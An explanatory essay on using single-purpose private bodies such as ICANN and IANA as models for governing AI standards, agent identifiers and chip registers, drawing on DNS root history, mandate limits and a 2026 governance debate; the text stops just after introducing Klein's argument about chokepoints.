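# Narrow private technical bodies as a model for governing AI standards, identifiers and compute registries

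## What a single-purpose private technical body is

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that connects a web address, such as www.example.com, to the numerical address of the computer behind it. Someone who types that address in Lagos reaches the same site as someone who types it in Oslo. The people who keep the DNS consistent work mostly outside government, for a few organisations with narrow, clearly defined jobs. Researchers and companies have suggested running some of AI's shared technical resources in a similar way, including standards, identifiers for models and agents, and a register of chips.

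Names in the DNS form a hierarchy: www.example.com sits inside example.com, which sits inside .com. Above .com is the root, a file that lists every top-level domain (the last part of an address, such as .com or .uk) and where to find the servers for it. Every lookup in principle starts there, but computers store earlier answers, for up to two days in the case of the root. According to the root server operators' *FAQ*, typically fewer than 1% of queries need fresh contact with the root. Somebody still has to keep a single version of the file, because if two rival versions listed servers run by different operators for .com, the same address could lead two people to different sites.

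Several organisations share that work. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, approves a new top-level domain and passes the details to Verisign, a US company. According to dig.watch, Verisign then edits the root file, signs it, publishes it on a distribution server and tells the root server operators that a new version is ready. It does this under a services agreement with ICANN. The operators are twelve organisations with servers at thousands of sites. They have committed to serving every user and network on the same terms, and they feel free to ignore letters asking them to block a country. Until 2016 the US Department of Commerce also had to authorise each change to the root, but no government does so today.

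### The definition and the three jobs

A single-purpose body is an organisation outside government whose founding documents limit it to one technical job. The job concerns a technical resource that many parties must share or refer to in the same way. ICANN is the usual example, although its mission is slightly broader than one job. *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) includes in that mission domain names, internet addresses, the code values inside internet protocols and some coordination of the root servers. All of these belong to the internet's systems of unique identifiers, and the bylaws forbid ICANN from acting outside its mission.

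Such a body might write a standard, assign identifiers or keep a register. These tasks are quite different, but proposals for AI often give all three to one organisation without comment.

Writing a standard means agreeing a specification that others will follow so that their products or practices match. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) counts among standards the design of a connector, a data format, a safety test and the way a company manages its risks. Dedicated organisations write most standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the core internet protocols, has no headquarters or formal membership, and anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings. Nobody has to adopt its standards. A single firm can also set a standard by winning the market, as Nvidia did with CUDA, a software platform that developers of advanced models could at one point hardly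 work without.

Assigning identifiers is a simpler task. An identifier is a name or number that points to exactly one thing within a system, and someone has to make sure the same one isn't assigned twice. For example, port 80 carries web pages, and status code 404 means a page is missing. These numbers are arbitrary, and port 81 would have worked as well as port 80 if everyone had used it.

A registry is an authoritative list that records which thing has which identifier and who is responsible for it. Someone has to maintain it for as long as the things in it exist. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives company registration as the basic case, in which a company has to name an agent who can accept legal papers, and from then on people can sue it. Entries go out of date when owners sell or merge their companies, and some owners lie. A registry like this therefore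 needs a way to check what people report, which a list of port numbers hardly needs.

The IETF sets the rules for each registry of internet protocol values in its published documents, and the staff of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) create the registry and fill it in. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that works alongside the IETF, reviews the results. In an introductory booklet, IANA (2015) counted more than 2,800 of these registries and sub-registries, and stated that the operator, the organisation that runs them day to day, neither creates nor interprets policy. The operator is now Public Technical Identifiers, an ICANN affiliate, according to IANA's home page. One practical benefit of this split is that there is little point in lobbying the operator, because it cannot change the rules.

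### Regulators, treaty bodies, trade associations and certifiers

A regulator holds legal power from the state and can punish people who never agreed to its rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a national registry of products that contain nuclear material, as a single-purpose body might, but it also inspects the manufacturers and enforces safety standards. People comply with a private body's rules because a contract requires it or because another party they depend on insists. ICANN, a private body, disclaims any "governmentally authorized regulatory authority" in its bylaws, which also bar it from regulating the services that use its identifiers or the content they carry.

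A treaty organisation is created by agreement between states, and its members are states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is often cited as a model in writing on AI. A treaty can oblige a government to let inspectors in. A private body cannot do that, but it can start work without waiting for ratification.

A trade association speaks for its members. In March 2026 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill that would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips, and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who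 cosponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Even if Foster is right, the association was doing what its members pay it to do. A body that kept the register of those chips would owe an honest answer to the members' customers, competitors and governments as well.

A certifier checks whether a particular firm or product meets a standard, and grants or withholds a label. Certifiers can compete with one another, as they do in forestry, the classic example. Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, cite figures showing that certified forest grew from nothing in 1993 to 323 million hectares in 2008, under more than 50 coexisting schemes. That many labels may confuse shoppers, but the timber trade continues. The keeper of a unique list, such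 as the DNS root, cannot have competitors in this way, because rival roots would break the single set of names that the root is supposed to provide. It therefore matters which kind of body an AI proposal describes.

### The three AI resources

AI standards are written specifications for how people build, test, document and manage AI systems, and for how those systems connect to one another. Developers need them to avoid facing a different test from every customer, and buyers need them to compare products. Regulators can use them to specify what words such as "robust" or "transparent" require, since engineers can do little with the words alone. Standards come from many separate organisations, which differ in who may join and who may vote. Some are industry consortia, made up mostly of companies. Others are multistakeholder bodies, in which companies share decisions with technical experts,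 civil society and sometimes governments.

Identifiers for models and agents would let people establish which AI system they are dealing with and who answers for it. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or writing code, on someone's behalf. A shop that receives an order from an agent would like to know whose agent it is, and so would governments. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to an official, Doug Cossa, the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity. Many suppliers already offer or are developing ways to identify agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares registries tied to particular agent protocols, a company product called Entra Agent ID, and the NANDA Index, which a consortium is to govern from MIT. In *What Exactly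 Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that several groups discussed agent identity at the IETF's 127th meeting, and wonders what identifying agents will reveal about the people behind them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, is also working on agent identity, and Booth (2026) writes about it there in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The European Union already requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register them, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that most agents probably fall outside that requirement.

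A compute register would record who owns the specialised chips that supply most of the processing power for AI, and where those chips are. Export-control officials want this most, because large-scale smuggling undermines US controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how far location checks could help enforce those controls. Future inspectors of an international AI agreement would also want a register. No one currently supplies a shared one, and manufacturers, sellers and data centres hold what records exist. The US Chip Security Act, which legislators were considering for the annual defence bill in November 2026, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the March version as letting the Commerce Department choose among about four mechanisms,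 including periodic inspections and location signals from the chip itself. The Act would impose a duty on exports, which would not necessarily lead to a public register.

### Who wants a private body and who wants a government

Mueller and Yoo want private bodies to lead on standards, with strategic help from governments. They call this a "second-best" answer, and the alternative they have in mind is regulation as legislatures actually produce it, such as the EU's AI Act.

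For models, McKernon and colleagues instead want national registries that governments oversee directly, with fines for developers who do not comply and as little outsourcing as possible. Proposals for agents vary more. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scheme by Werbach that borrows from company law and offers legal protection to those who register, so it would need at least the backing of a state. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of legal entities through which agents would act, and would let either the state or a designated authority vouch for the entries. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* looks to neutral governance modelled on ICANN. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, propose a non-profit to identify AI systems that write scientific papers, so that no publisher, technology company or government can capture the registry. The same non-profit would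 also set the data format, settle disputes and enforce disclosure, which may be too much work for one small organisation. The Linux Foundation (2026), a private non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch an Agent Name Service built on the DNS. By November the project had seven specification documents and eleven supporting organisations, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026).

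Most proposals for tracking chips rely on states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have the United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from fabrication to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would make owners register their chips and locations with a central regulator, and rates this as feasible within a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours an international oversight body that would receive reports from chip makers on what they produce and where it goes. A few people have suggested an international non-profit instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international schemes at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

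The more a register depends on people who don't want to register, the more its designers rely on the state. A company that runs an honest agent usually wants others to find and recognise it, so it will register with little pressure, whereas a chip smuggler or a developer with something awkward to report will need much more.

### Scope, legitimacy and accountability

Scope is the range of things a body may do. The mandate is the written form of that scope, and scope creep is the growth of the body's work beyond it. Almost any proposal can list what its body would do, so a list of what the body must refuse is more revealing. For example, ICANN may not act as a domain registry or registrar in competition with the firms its policies affect. If the founding document of an agent registry doesn't specify whether the registry must refuse requests to rate agents' safety, or to remove an agent whose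 owner has offended a government, the board will be able to decide that later.

Legitimacy concerns why anyone should accept the body's decisions. Building on the work of the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, Mena and Palazzo distinguish input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy is acceptance earned by who takes part and how they decide. Mena and Palazzo judge it by inclusion, fair procedure, an effort at consensus, and transparency. Output legitimacy is acceptance earned by results: how many of the relevant parties the rules cover, whether the rules solve the problem, and whether anyone enforces them. (*Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) treats the quality of the process as a separate category; Mena and Palazzo mostly include it in input legitimacy.) A proposal therefore has to explain whether the people bound by a rule have a real part in making it, and how an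 outsider would find out whether the rule works.

It is easy to tell whether the DNS works, because millions of users would notice a failure. Traffic floods have degraded part of the root server system, most recently in 2016, but there are no known reports of errors that users could see. With an AI safety standard, years might pass before anyone could tell whether the firms that followed it caused less harm. In the meantime, the body that wrote it would have to rely on the fairness of its procedure to justify the standard.

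In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing minutes does not meet this definition if no reader can act on them. Anyone assessing a proposal therefore needs to know who, by name, could call the body to account and what would happen if they were dissatisfied.

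### The order of the design decisions

Anyone founding such a body, or evaluating a plan for one, faces the main decisions in roughly the same order, because each decision narrows the options for the next.

1. **Need.** Does the resource require one coordinator, or can several lists or standards live side by side?
2. **Mandate.** What may the coordinator do, and what must it leave alone?
3. **Power.** Why would anyone obey? The answer may be a contract, a delegation (a government's handing over of a public task), or a gatekeeper, whose refusal to deal with rule-breakers makes a private rule binding in practice.
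4. **Representation and money.** Who votes, who pays, and how can the founders prevent capture, in which the interests that the body should constrain or serve even-handedly come to control it?
5. **Review and failure.** Who hears an appeal, who can replace the operator, and who keeps the register running if the organisation collapses?

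## Deciding whether a resource needs one coordinator

Setting up an organisation is expensive, and once it exists, its staff and members have reasons to keep it going. So before anyone drafts bylaws, they should check whether the resource needs a coordinator at all, meaning one organisation whose decisions everyone else has to build on. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Must entries be unique across the whole system?
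2. Is there a point that users cannot route around?
3. Can someone make the technical decision without settling a dispute over values?
4. What does it cost users to leave for a rival?

The DNS root is probably the strongest case for a single coordinator, and even there some of the answers are mixed.

### How the root zone reaches a user

The root file is formally called the root zone. If the organisation that runs .org wants to move to new servers, it sends the change to Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). PTI validates the request before Verisign carries it out, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020). Verisign publishes a signed file at least once a day, according to CircleID's *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement*.

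Most people's computers never contact the root servers. They send their queries to a resolver, a machine that looks up names for them and usually belongs to their internet provider. A resolver needs to find the root servers before it can look up anything else, so its software comes with a list of their addresses. Only that list ties the resolver to ICANN's root, and the resolver's owner can replace it with the addresses of a rival's root servers. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) describes every such resolver as one that in effect "delegates" the root to the servers of its choice.

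### One name, two holders

Names in the DNS have to be unique because the protocol cannot handle conflicting definitions. If two parties define the same name differently, the resolver accepts the first answer it finds and cannot detect any other. The Internet Architecture Board considered whether two authorities could share a domain, with one assigning names that have an odd number of characters and the other assigning names that have an even number. That would work, but the two would first have to agree on the rule, and they would then be jointly running a single name space.

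In 2000 two companies claimed the name .biz. Atlantic Root Network, a small company, was offering .biz addresses through several rival roots when ICANN chose NeuLevel on 15 November to run a separate .biz in the main root. Atlantic Root's president complained to a US Senate committee (Gallegos, 2001, *ICANN Governance*). When both versions are running, a .biz address can lead to different sites depending on which root the resolver uses, and the user gets no warning. Email can be misdirected in the same way.

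Edelman's *Analysis of Registrations in the ARNI .BIZ Top-Level Domain* counted 3,778 names in Atlantic Root's .biz in June 2001. Only 297 of them, held by five registrants, dated from on or before the day of ICANN's choice. The oldest dated from 23 October 2000, three weeks after ICANN's deadline for applications. Atlantic Root had registered 189 of the names to itself, and Edelman's script found web pages at five of those. Few people can have lost a working address, although the technical problem would have been the same if millions had.

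A rival root can operate without making any address lead to two places. Mueller (2001) pointed out in *Competing DNS Roots* that a rival can copy ICANN's whole list and add its own endings. Its users can then reach everything, while ICANN's users can reach everything except the additions. Two roots could also agree to recognise each other's names. Addresses conflict only when both roots assign the same ending to different holders, and the dominant root can cause that itself by assigning an ending already in use elsewhere. The DNS therefore needs a single agreed set of assignments. Having one organisation keep that set is simplest, but the technical argument alone doesn't establish that the organisation has to be ICANN.

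### What users can and cannot route around

A DNS resolver can work without the root servers. APNIC's *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025) describes how a resolver can keep a full copy of the root zone, fetched from any source, and check that it is authentic using a cryptographic digest in the file. Google's public resolver already keeps a local copy. If every resolver did so, the root servers would handle far fewer queries, but everyone would still depend on whoever decides what the root zone contains.

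The people who choose the default settings also matter. According to Mueller, about 90% of the world's computers relied on one program, BIND, for those defaults in 2001. He thought a company as large as Microsoft or America Online could move millions of users to a new root by changing its software's settings, and that a populous country might do the same by regulation. A search for the chokepoint in another system should therefore cover the agreed content and the defaults as well as the machines.

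### Technical decisions and disputes over values

PTI can confirm that a request comes from the right operator without taking a political position. For two-letter country endings, it relies on the international list ISO 3166, so it doesn't have to decide which territories deserve one. ICANN also refused to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine, which Mueller treats as a sign of its neutrality, according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. The refusal had political consequences, but ICANN could defend it without judging the war.

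Deciding who gets a new domain ending is much harder to keep technical. When ICANN had approved only seven, Mueller saw no technical obstacle to adding thousands. The scarcity was therefore a policy choice, and it gave ICANN power over applicants. A later contest over .africa lasted years. Fixed rules reduce the room for argument, but they can still exclude a popular name. The blockchain service ENS claims more than 1.6 million registrations under .eth, yet Domain Incite reports that .eth can never enter ICANN's root because ETH is the protected three-letter code for Ethiopia.

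For the root, therefore, maintaining entries is technical work, but handing out new ones mostly is not. A founder who finds the same split elsewhere can give the contested choice to a different body or tie it to a list that someone else already keeps. Calling the whole job technical would be risky, because others may notice the part that isn't.

### The cost of leaving

A resolver's owner can switch roots for free, but almost nobody can reach names registered in the new root. ICANN's technology office explained in *OCTO-34 Challenges with Alternative Name Systems* (2022) that a link to such a name produces an error unless users install special software or change their settings. Few people will do that until the new root has sites worth visiting, and few sites will move there until people can reach them. Mueller considered this network effect the only real barrier to a rival root.

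It has been enough so far. In June 2026 the domain seller Namecheap ended its support for Handshake, a blockchain-based rival to the DNS root. Webhosting.today's *Namecheap Ends Handshake TLD Support as Web3 Domain Projects Retreat* (2026) describes Namecheap as one of Handshake's largest retail outlets and puts the price of Handshake's token at about half a cent, down from about 85 cents in 2021. The token price reflects speculation more than use, but losing a major seller makes it harder for ordinary customers to join.

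The difficulty of leaving suggests that people value being in the same system as everyone else, but it also means that they can't easily punish a bad coordinator by going elsewhere. Mueller wanted governments to permit rival roots for that reason, and argued that one could succeed only if ICANN was "doing something seriously wrong". This protection is fairly weak, because ICANN could treat its users quite badly before leaving became worthwhile. If users can leave easily, several providers can compete and a single body may be unnecessary. Otherwise, the founders have to provide the accountability that would have come from competition.

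### Uniqueness without an authority

Something can need unique identifiers without needing anyone to hand them out. Suppose that every computer creates its own identifiers by drawing 128 random bits, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible values. Any two identifiers then match with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸. Among n identifiers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about n²/2, so the chance of any collision at all is roughly

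n²/2 × 1/2¹²⁸ = n²/2¹²⁹.

For a billion identifiers, each made of 128 random bits, the probability of a collision is about 10¹⁸ divided by 6.8 × 10³⁸, or roughly 1.5 × 10⁻²¹. It would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ identifiers to raise that probability to one half. The parties have to agree on the format and use sound random-number generators, but nobody has to keep a list of the identifiers in use.

Short identifiers are more likely than long ones to clash when chosen at random. Internet port numbers have only 16 bits, which gives 65,536 values. If services picked theirs at random, there would be an even chance of a clash among about 300 services. That is a good reason to have IANA assign port numbers.

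Random numbers also leave three jobs undone. One is deciding who gets a readable name. People want such names because they can't remember random numbers, and two businesses may want the same one. Sellers of blockchain names ran into this problem after leaving ICANN's system. In October 2022 Unstoppable Domains switched off its .coin ending because another project, Emercoin, had created a .coin earlier. This made more than 116,000 names largely useless, according to Murphy (2022), in *Unstoppable Domains stops over 116,000 domains as alt-root TLD goes dark*. By the following February, the sellers had begun to build a new coordinator. Unstoppable Domains and others had formed an alliance, and Fortune's *Unstoppable pledges patent non-aggression pact across expanded Web3 Domain Alliance* (2023) reports that preventing such collisions was one of its main goals.

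The next job is to establish who owns an identifier. Anyone can copy a random number, so the number alone doesn't prove who holds it. A cryptographic key helps, because only its holder can produce a valid signature, and a blockchain can record each transfer. But someone still has to decide what happens after a theft, a lost key or a disputed sale, and other people have to accept the record. Unstoppable Domains' *FAQ on .coin TLD* told customers that they still owned their .coin names, although the names no longer worked with the company's services. The blockchain still recorded their ownership, but few programs would now recognise the names.

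The remaining job is vouching that a claim is true. A key can show that the same party signed two messages, but not that the party is a bank. Someone has to check that, and the people who rely on the check have to agree on which checkers to trust. Several organisations can share the checking, so this job needs less central control than a set of readable names does.

### The 2026 exchange over "AI has no root"

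Early in 2026, a group of people with long experience of internet governance argued over whether any of this applies to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already named ICANN in a Washington Post article as a possible model for setting AI norms, according to Ma (2024) in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*.

Chris McElroy, a veteran of several internet governance working groups, opened the exchange in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* with a list of questions. In one, he noted that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, whereas "AI has no root," and asked whether that made AI harder or easier to govern.

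Mark Datysgeld replied in the comments that the DNS has a chokepoint AI is unlikely to have, because everyone needs the same root for their names to work everywhere. Anyone who dislikes the rules on a language model can copy the weights of an open one (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves), retrain it and run it independently. Datysgeld thought the useful question was where AI's chokepoints are. He suggested chip supply, distribution platforms and compliance rules, but doubted that any of them would be impossible to get around.

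He is right about models that are already public, since nobody can recall the copies. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) adds that people can now run capable models on a small desktop computer, and that volunteers' machines across the internet have trained a model with 72 billion parameters. But the same paper lists models that their developers offer only through a controlled service or to selected partners, so someone who wants one cannot simply copy it. Whether a chokepoint holds therefore depends on which model a person needs and how long they are willing to wait for an equally good open one.

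Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford who also serves on ICANN's nominating committee, answered McElroy in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. He wrote that people wanted "one world, one Internet" in the internet's early years, but hardly anyone wants a single AI, and users and governments mostly want more choice. He did think the internet's bottom-up decision-making was worth keeping, with power shared beyond large companies and governments. In his view, AI governance has almost none of that at present.

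Sophia Bekele, whose company fought ICANN over .africa, thought Mok was recommending ICANN as a model. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she objected that ICANN's narrow job had never covered content or markets, and that companies that won cases against it often got no real remedy. Mok corrected her in a comment on 7 March, writing that he had argued against using ICANN as the model and agreed with much of what she said. Bekele replied that she had relied partly on a July 2024 LinkedIn post of his, and quoted from it. The quoted passage matches Altman's article exactly, so Mok may just have been sharing it. Bekele and Mok agreed on the main point but differed more over what ICANN's record shows. Mok credited ICANN with including civil society from the start.

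McElroy's observation is correct about models, because a thousand different ones can operate at once without making any of them unreachable. It applies less clearly to the shared resources around them. If people want readable names for AI agents that mean the same thing everywhere, they will need an agreed list, and that list could become a root. Alejandro Pisanty, of Mexico's national university, allowed for this possibility when he wrote that AI has no central point of control or coordination, "not yet at least", in a mailing-list discussion that Crépin-Leblond (2026) started about Mok's article.

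### Is AI a separate thing to govern?

Mueller, who wrote about the rival roots in 2001, has a more basic objection. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that "AI" is a label for many different machine-learning applications that run on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. He matched five proposals for governing AI to those four parts and concluded that the proposals would require control over all of them, which amounts to "total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead. An earlier version, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), calls the concept of AI governance meaningless.

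This is a strong argument against founding one body to govern AI. The four questions above don't make sense for AI as a whole, because AI has no entries that could be unique or duplicated. The argument is much weaker against a body that looks after one resource. The DNS is also part of distributed computing, and almost every application uses it, yet ICANN coordinates the root without controlling the world's data or chips. Rules for each application also leave a gap where applications share something. For example, a shop and a bank that deal with the same AI agent would both benefit from identifying it the same way.

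"Total control" also doesn't follow from "touches all four parts." How much coverage a scheme needs depends on its purpose. Company registers, for example, are useful despite gaps and false entries.

Mueller's case is strongest when applied to a worldwide pause in AI development, which would need nearly complete coverage. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. The Internet Governance Project, the research group Mueller heads, responded in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). It argued that every government and computer firm would have to take part, that each would have a strong incentive to defect, and that nobody could force a large state to comply. The group had earlier promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that the hard part was getting rival states to commit.

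A private coordinator can rely on self-interest to keep networks in the DNS, because a network that leaves the common root loses contact with other people. But a company that leaves a pause may gain a lead over its competitors, so a private coordinator would need someone with the power to stop companies from leaving.

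## Writing a narrow mandate and keeping to it

People who cannot easily leave a coordinator need another protection from it, most obviously a founding document that narrowly limits its job. ICANN has worked under written limits since 1998, and the disputes over them suggest which kinds of wording work in practice.

### What the US government asked for in 1998

In the late 1990s the US government controlled the internet's names and numbers through contracts. IANA worked under government arrangements, and a company called Network Solutions ran .com and other popular domain endings under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. According to BTW Media, this system had become hard to defend because businesses complained about the lack of competition, trademark disputes were increasing, and more users lived outside the United States.

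The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 1998 and received more than 650 comments, totaling about 2,000 pages. Becky Burr, an official who worked on the policy, told a House subcommittee that the comments showed "overwhelming, nearly consensus" support for a private non-profit corporation. The commenters were people who followed such proceedings, so their views are weak evidence of what most internet users wanted.

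In June the department dropped the detailed rules and issued a policy statement known as the White Paper. The statement contained no mandatory provisions and lacked "the force and effect of law" (Federal Register, 1998). The department would carry it out by signing agreements with a suitable body. ICANN incorporated in California on 30 September, amended its governing documents after the department raised concerns about membership and financial accountability, and signed a memorandum with the department on 25 November.

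Under the White Paper, the new body would direct the allocation of blocks of internet addresses to regional registries, oversee the root server system, decide when new top-level domains could enter the root, and coordinate the other code values that networks need. Its work was not supposed to grow beyond what IANA already did. NTIA, the Commerce agency in charge, stressed in its press release that the policy did "NOT propose a monolithic structure for Internet governance".

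The list of tasks was short, but it gave its holder a lot of power. Whoever decides when new endings enter the root also decides who may open a business selling names under them, and on what terms. A founder who wants a narrow body should therefore ask what each task lets its holder refuse, because the number of tasks is a poor measure of the body's power.

### The end of US oversight

The department originally planned to end its oversight by 30 September 2000, but it kept a contract with ICANN for the IANA work for another 16 years. In March 2014 it announced that it would do so, provided that no other government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, and ICANN's rewritten bylaws took effect the same day.

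While the contract ran, a US official who thought ICANN had strayed from its mandate could threaten to give the work to someone else. After the contract ended, that check had to come from ICANN's bylaws. The people who negotiated them gave community groups new powers to block or challenge the board, and made the mission clause much stricter.

### A closed list of tasks

The pre-2016 mission clause in ICANN's *Governance Documents* describes the job as coordinating the internet's identifiers "at the overall level" and introduces the tasks with "In particular", so a lawyer could read them as examples of a larger job. The later text introduces them with "Specifically". ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws* records that the October 2016 amendment also added provisos, including the ban on acting outside the mission.

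ICANN faces a further limit on two of the tasks, which it can perform only when another organisation asks. It provides registries for internet numbers at the request of the IETF and the regional address registries, and registries for protocol values at the request of the bodies that write the protocols.

Domain names have no outside client of this kind, so the bylaws rely on a test. A policy on names has to concern something for which "uniform or coordinated resolution is reasonably necessary" to keep the DNS open, interoperable, secure or stable, and it has to come from a bottom-up process. The test rules out policies that are merely desirable, although the word "reasonably" leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

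A closed list does little to limit a board that can add to it. ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025) explains that the board can change ordinary bylaws by a two-thirds vote, unless the community bodies reject the change. The mission is one of the "Fundamental Bylaws", which take a three-quarters vote of the board to change. At least three of five community bodies must then approve, and no more than one may object.

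As of October 2025, the community bodies had never rejected an amendment of either kind. In July 2026 they approved two more, neither of which changed the mission, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026). So nobody knows whether the lock would stop a determined board. Public comment has stopped at least one proposal. In 2024 ICANN abandoned an amendment about when community groups could exempt matters from its accountability procedures, because few commenters supported it.

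### The bar on regulating content

A body limited to a list of permitted tasks can still perform one of them for an improper reason. ICANN, for example, could use its authority over registrations to punish the publisher of an unpopular website. Its bylaws guard against this by barring it from regulating services and content, and they define regulating broadly, as imposing "rules and restrictions".

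The exceptions to the ban matter as much as the ban itself. ICANN may consider that people read domain names as words, which lets it deal with confusing names and trademarks. It may also enforce agreements "in service of its Mission", including the public interest commitments that registries make in their contracts.

The broadest exception protects registry and registrar agreements that were in force on 1 October 2016. Nobody can challenge their terms on the ground that they exceed ICANN's mission, and the protection extends to renewals. This gave companies certainty about deals they had already signed, but it also preserved any terms that the new mission might have forbidden.

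### The picket fence

A company that signs a contract with ICANN to run a domain ending also agrees to follow policies that do not exist yet. Few companies would accept that without some limit on the subjects those policies can cover. People at ICANN call the limit the "picket fence", and new policies bind the company if they fall inside it.

The picket fence goes back to the contract that Network Solutions signed on 10 November 1999, according to slides from ICANN (2018). Its topics now include the security of the registry's database, technical performance, and disputes over who may register a name. In 2015 Bruce Tonkin posted the then-current wording for the people drafting ICANN's new bylaws (Tonkin 2015, *Current "picket fence" defined in the current new gTLD registry agreement*). The bylaws now list the same kind of topics in annexes and declare everything in those annexes to be within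 ICANN's mission, so a registry cannot argue that a policy inside the fence is outside ICANN's powers.

According to slides from ICANN (2019), a new policy may not set the prices of registry services, alter the terms for renewing or ending the contract, or change the fees that the registry pays ICANN. It also may not loosen the limits on what policies can cover. ICANN's (2025) draft contract for the next set of domain endings keeps the same structure.

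ICANN's board can act faster in an emergency by adopting a temporary policy. Under contract language ICANN has published, the policy must be "as narrowly tailored as feasible", and the board must state how long it will last and immediately start the normal policy process.

The fence has one clear advantage over the bylaws because a company with money at stake can enforce it as a party to the contract. But it protects that company's interests. Registries would certainly fight a price cap that people who buy domain names might like. A founder who copies the fence should work out who is missing from the contract and give them some protection elsewhere.

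### Did the limits hold?

Trademark disputes tested the limits of ICANN's mandate almost immediately. In 1999 ICANN adopted a policy under which a trademark owner can ask a private panel to transfer a domain name without going to court. The owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to the mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Everyone who registers a .com name agrees to this policy in the registration contract.

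A panel can hardly assess bad faith without looking at how the holder used the domain name. The bylaws annex for registrars therefore covers disputes over registration, as opposed to use, "but including where such policies take into account use of the domain names". This compromise is awkward, but it isn't scope creep, because the White Paper had already described dispute resolution through registration contracts. The paper also left everyone's rights under national law intact, so either side can still go to court.

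Choosing new top-level domains has also been within the mission from the start, and this work has grown greatly. ICANN received 1,930 applications in 2012 and opened another round on 30 April 2026 with a fee of $227,000 per application, according to CircleID's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in ICANN's 2026 Round of gTLD Applications*. According to its March digest (ICANN, 2026), ICANN was seeking three Independent Objectors, who can oppose applications on behalf of a community or on limited public interest grounds, and had hired a consultancy to evaluate applicants who claim priority as representatives of a community. AI is a major theme among the names that companies have applied for, according to Hale (2026) in *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?*

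None of this breaks the bylaws, but it shows that a body can grow considerably without leaving its mandate if one of its permitted tasks involves choosing between rival claims.

ICANN's contracts used to require companies to publish the name and address of nearly everyone who registered a domain. EU data protection law made that legally risky from 25 May 2018, so the board adopted a temporary policy on 17 May. According to ICANN's *Consensus Policies*, the temporary policy expired in May 2019, the same month in which the board adopted a permanent replacement. The time limit on temporary policies forced ICANN to reach a decision within a year, but an interim policy kept the temporary arrangements going until companies had to comply fully with the replacement, on 21 August 2025.

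DNS abuse, ICANN's term for phishing, malware, botnets and a few related practices, is the hardest case at present. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registries and registrars to act when they have good evidence of such abuse. The companies could vote for that change because the limits on ICANN's mandate restrict only what it can impose on them. The definition leaves out hate speech and pirated films, but someone often has to look at a web page to tell whether it is phishing, so abuse of a name is hard to separate from bad content.

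ICANN is now working on further abuse policies, and the Stimson Center, a think tank, reports much discussion of how far they should reach. At a March meeting with ICANN's board, a business representative also complained about speed, noting that the current policy process would not finish its main stage until late 2027 (transcript, ICANN 2026). "DNS abuse occurs in hours or days, but ICANN policy develops in years," the speaker said. The slow procedure protects registries from hasty rules but also helps phishers.

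### Klein's argument about chokepoints

Hans Klein, a public policy scholar at Georgia Tech, thought that the technical job could not be cleanly separated from the power to govern. In *ICANN and Internet Governance* (2002), he took from the political scientist Robert Dahl a list of four things any government needs, and found all four in the DNS.

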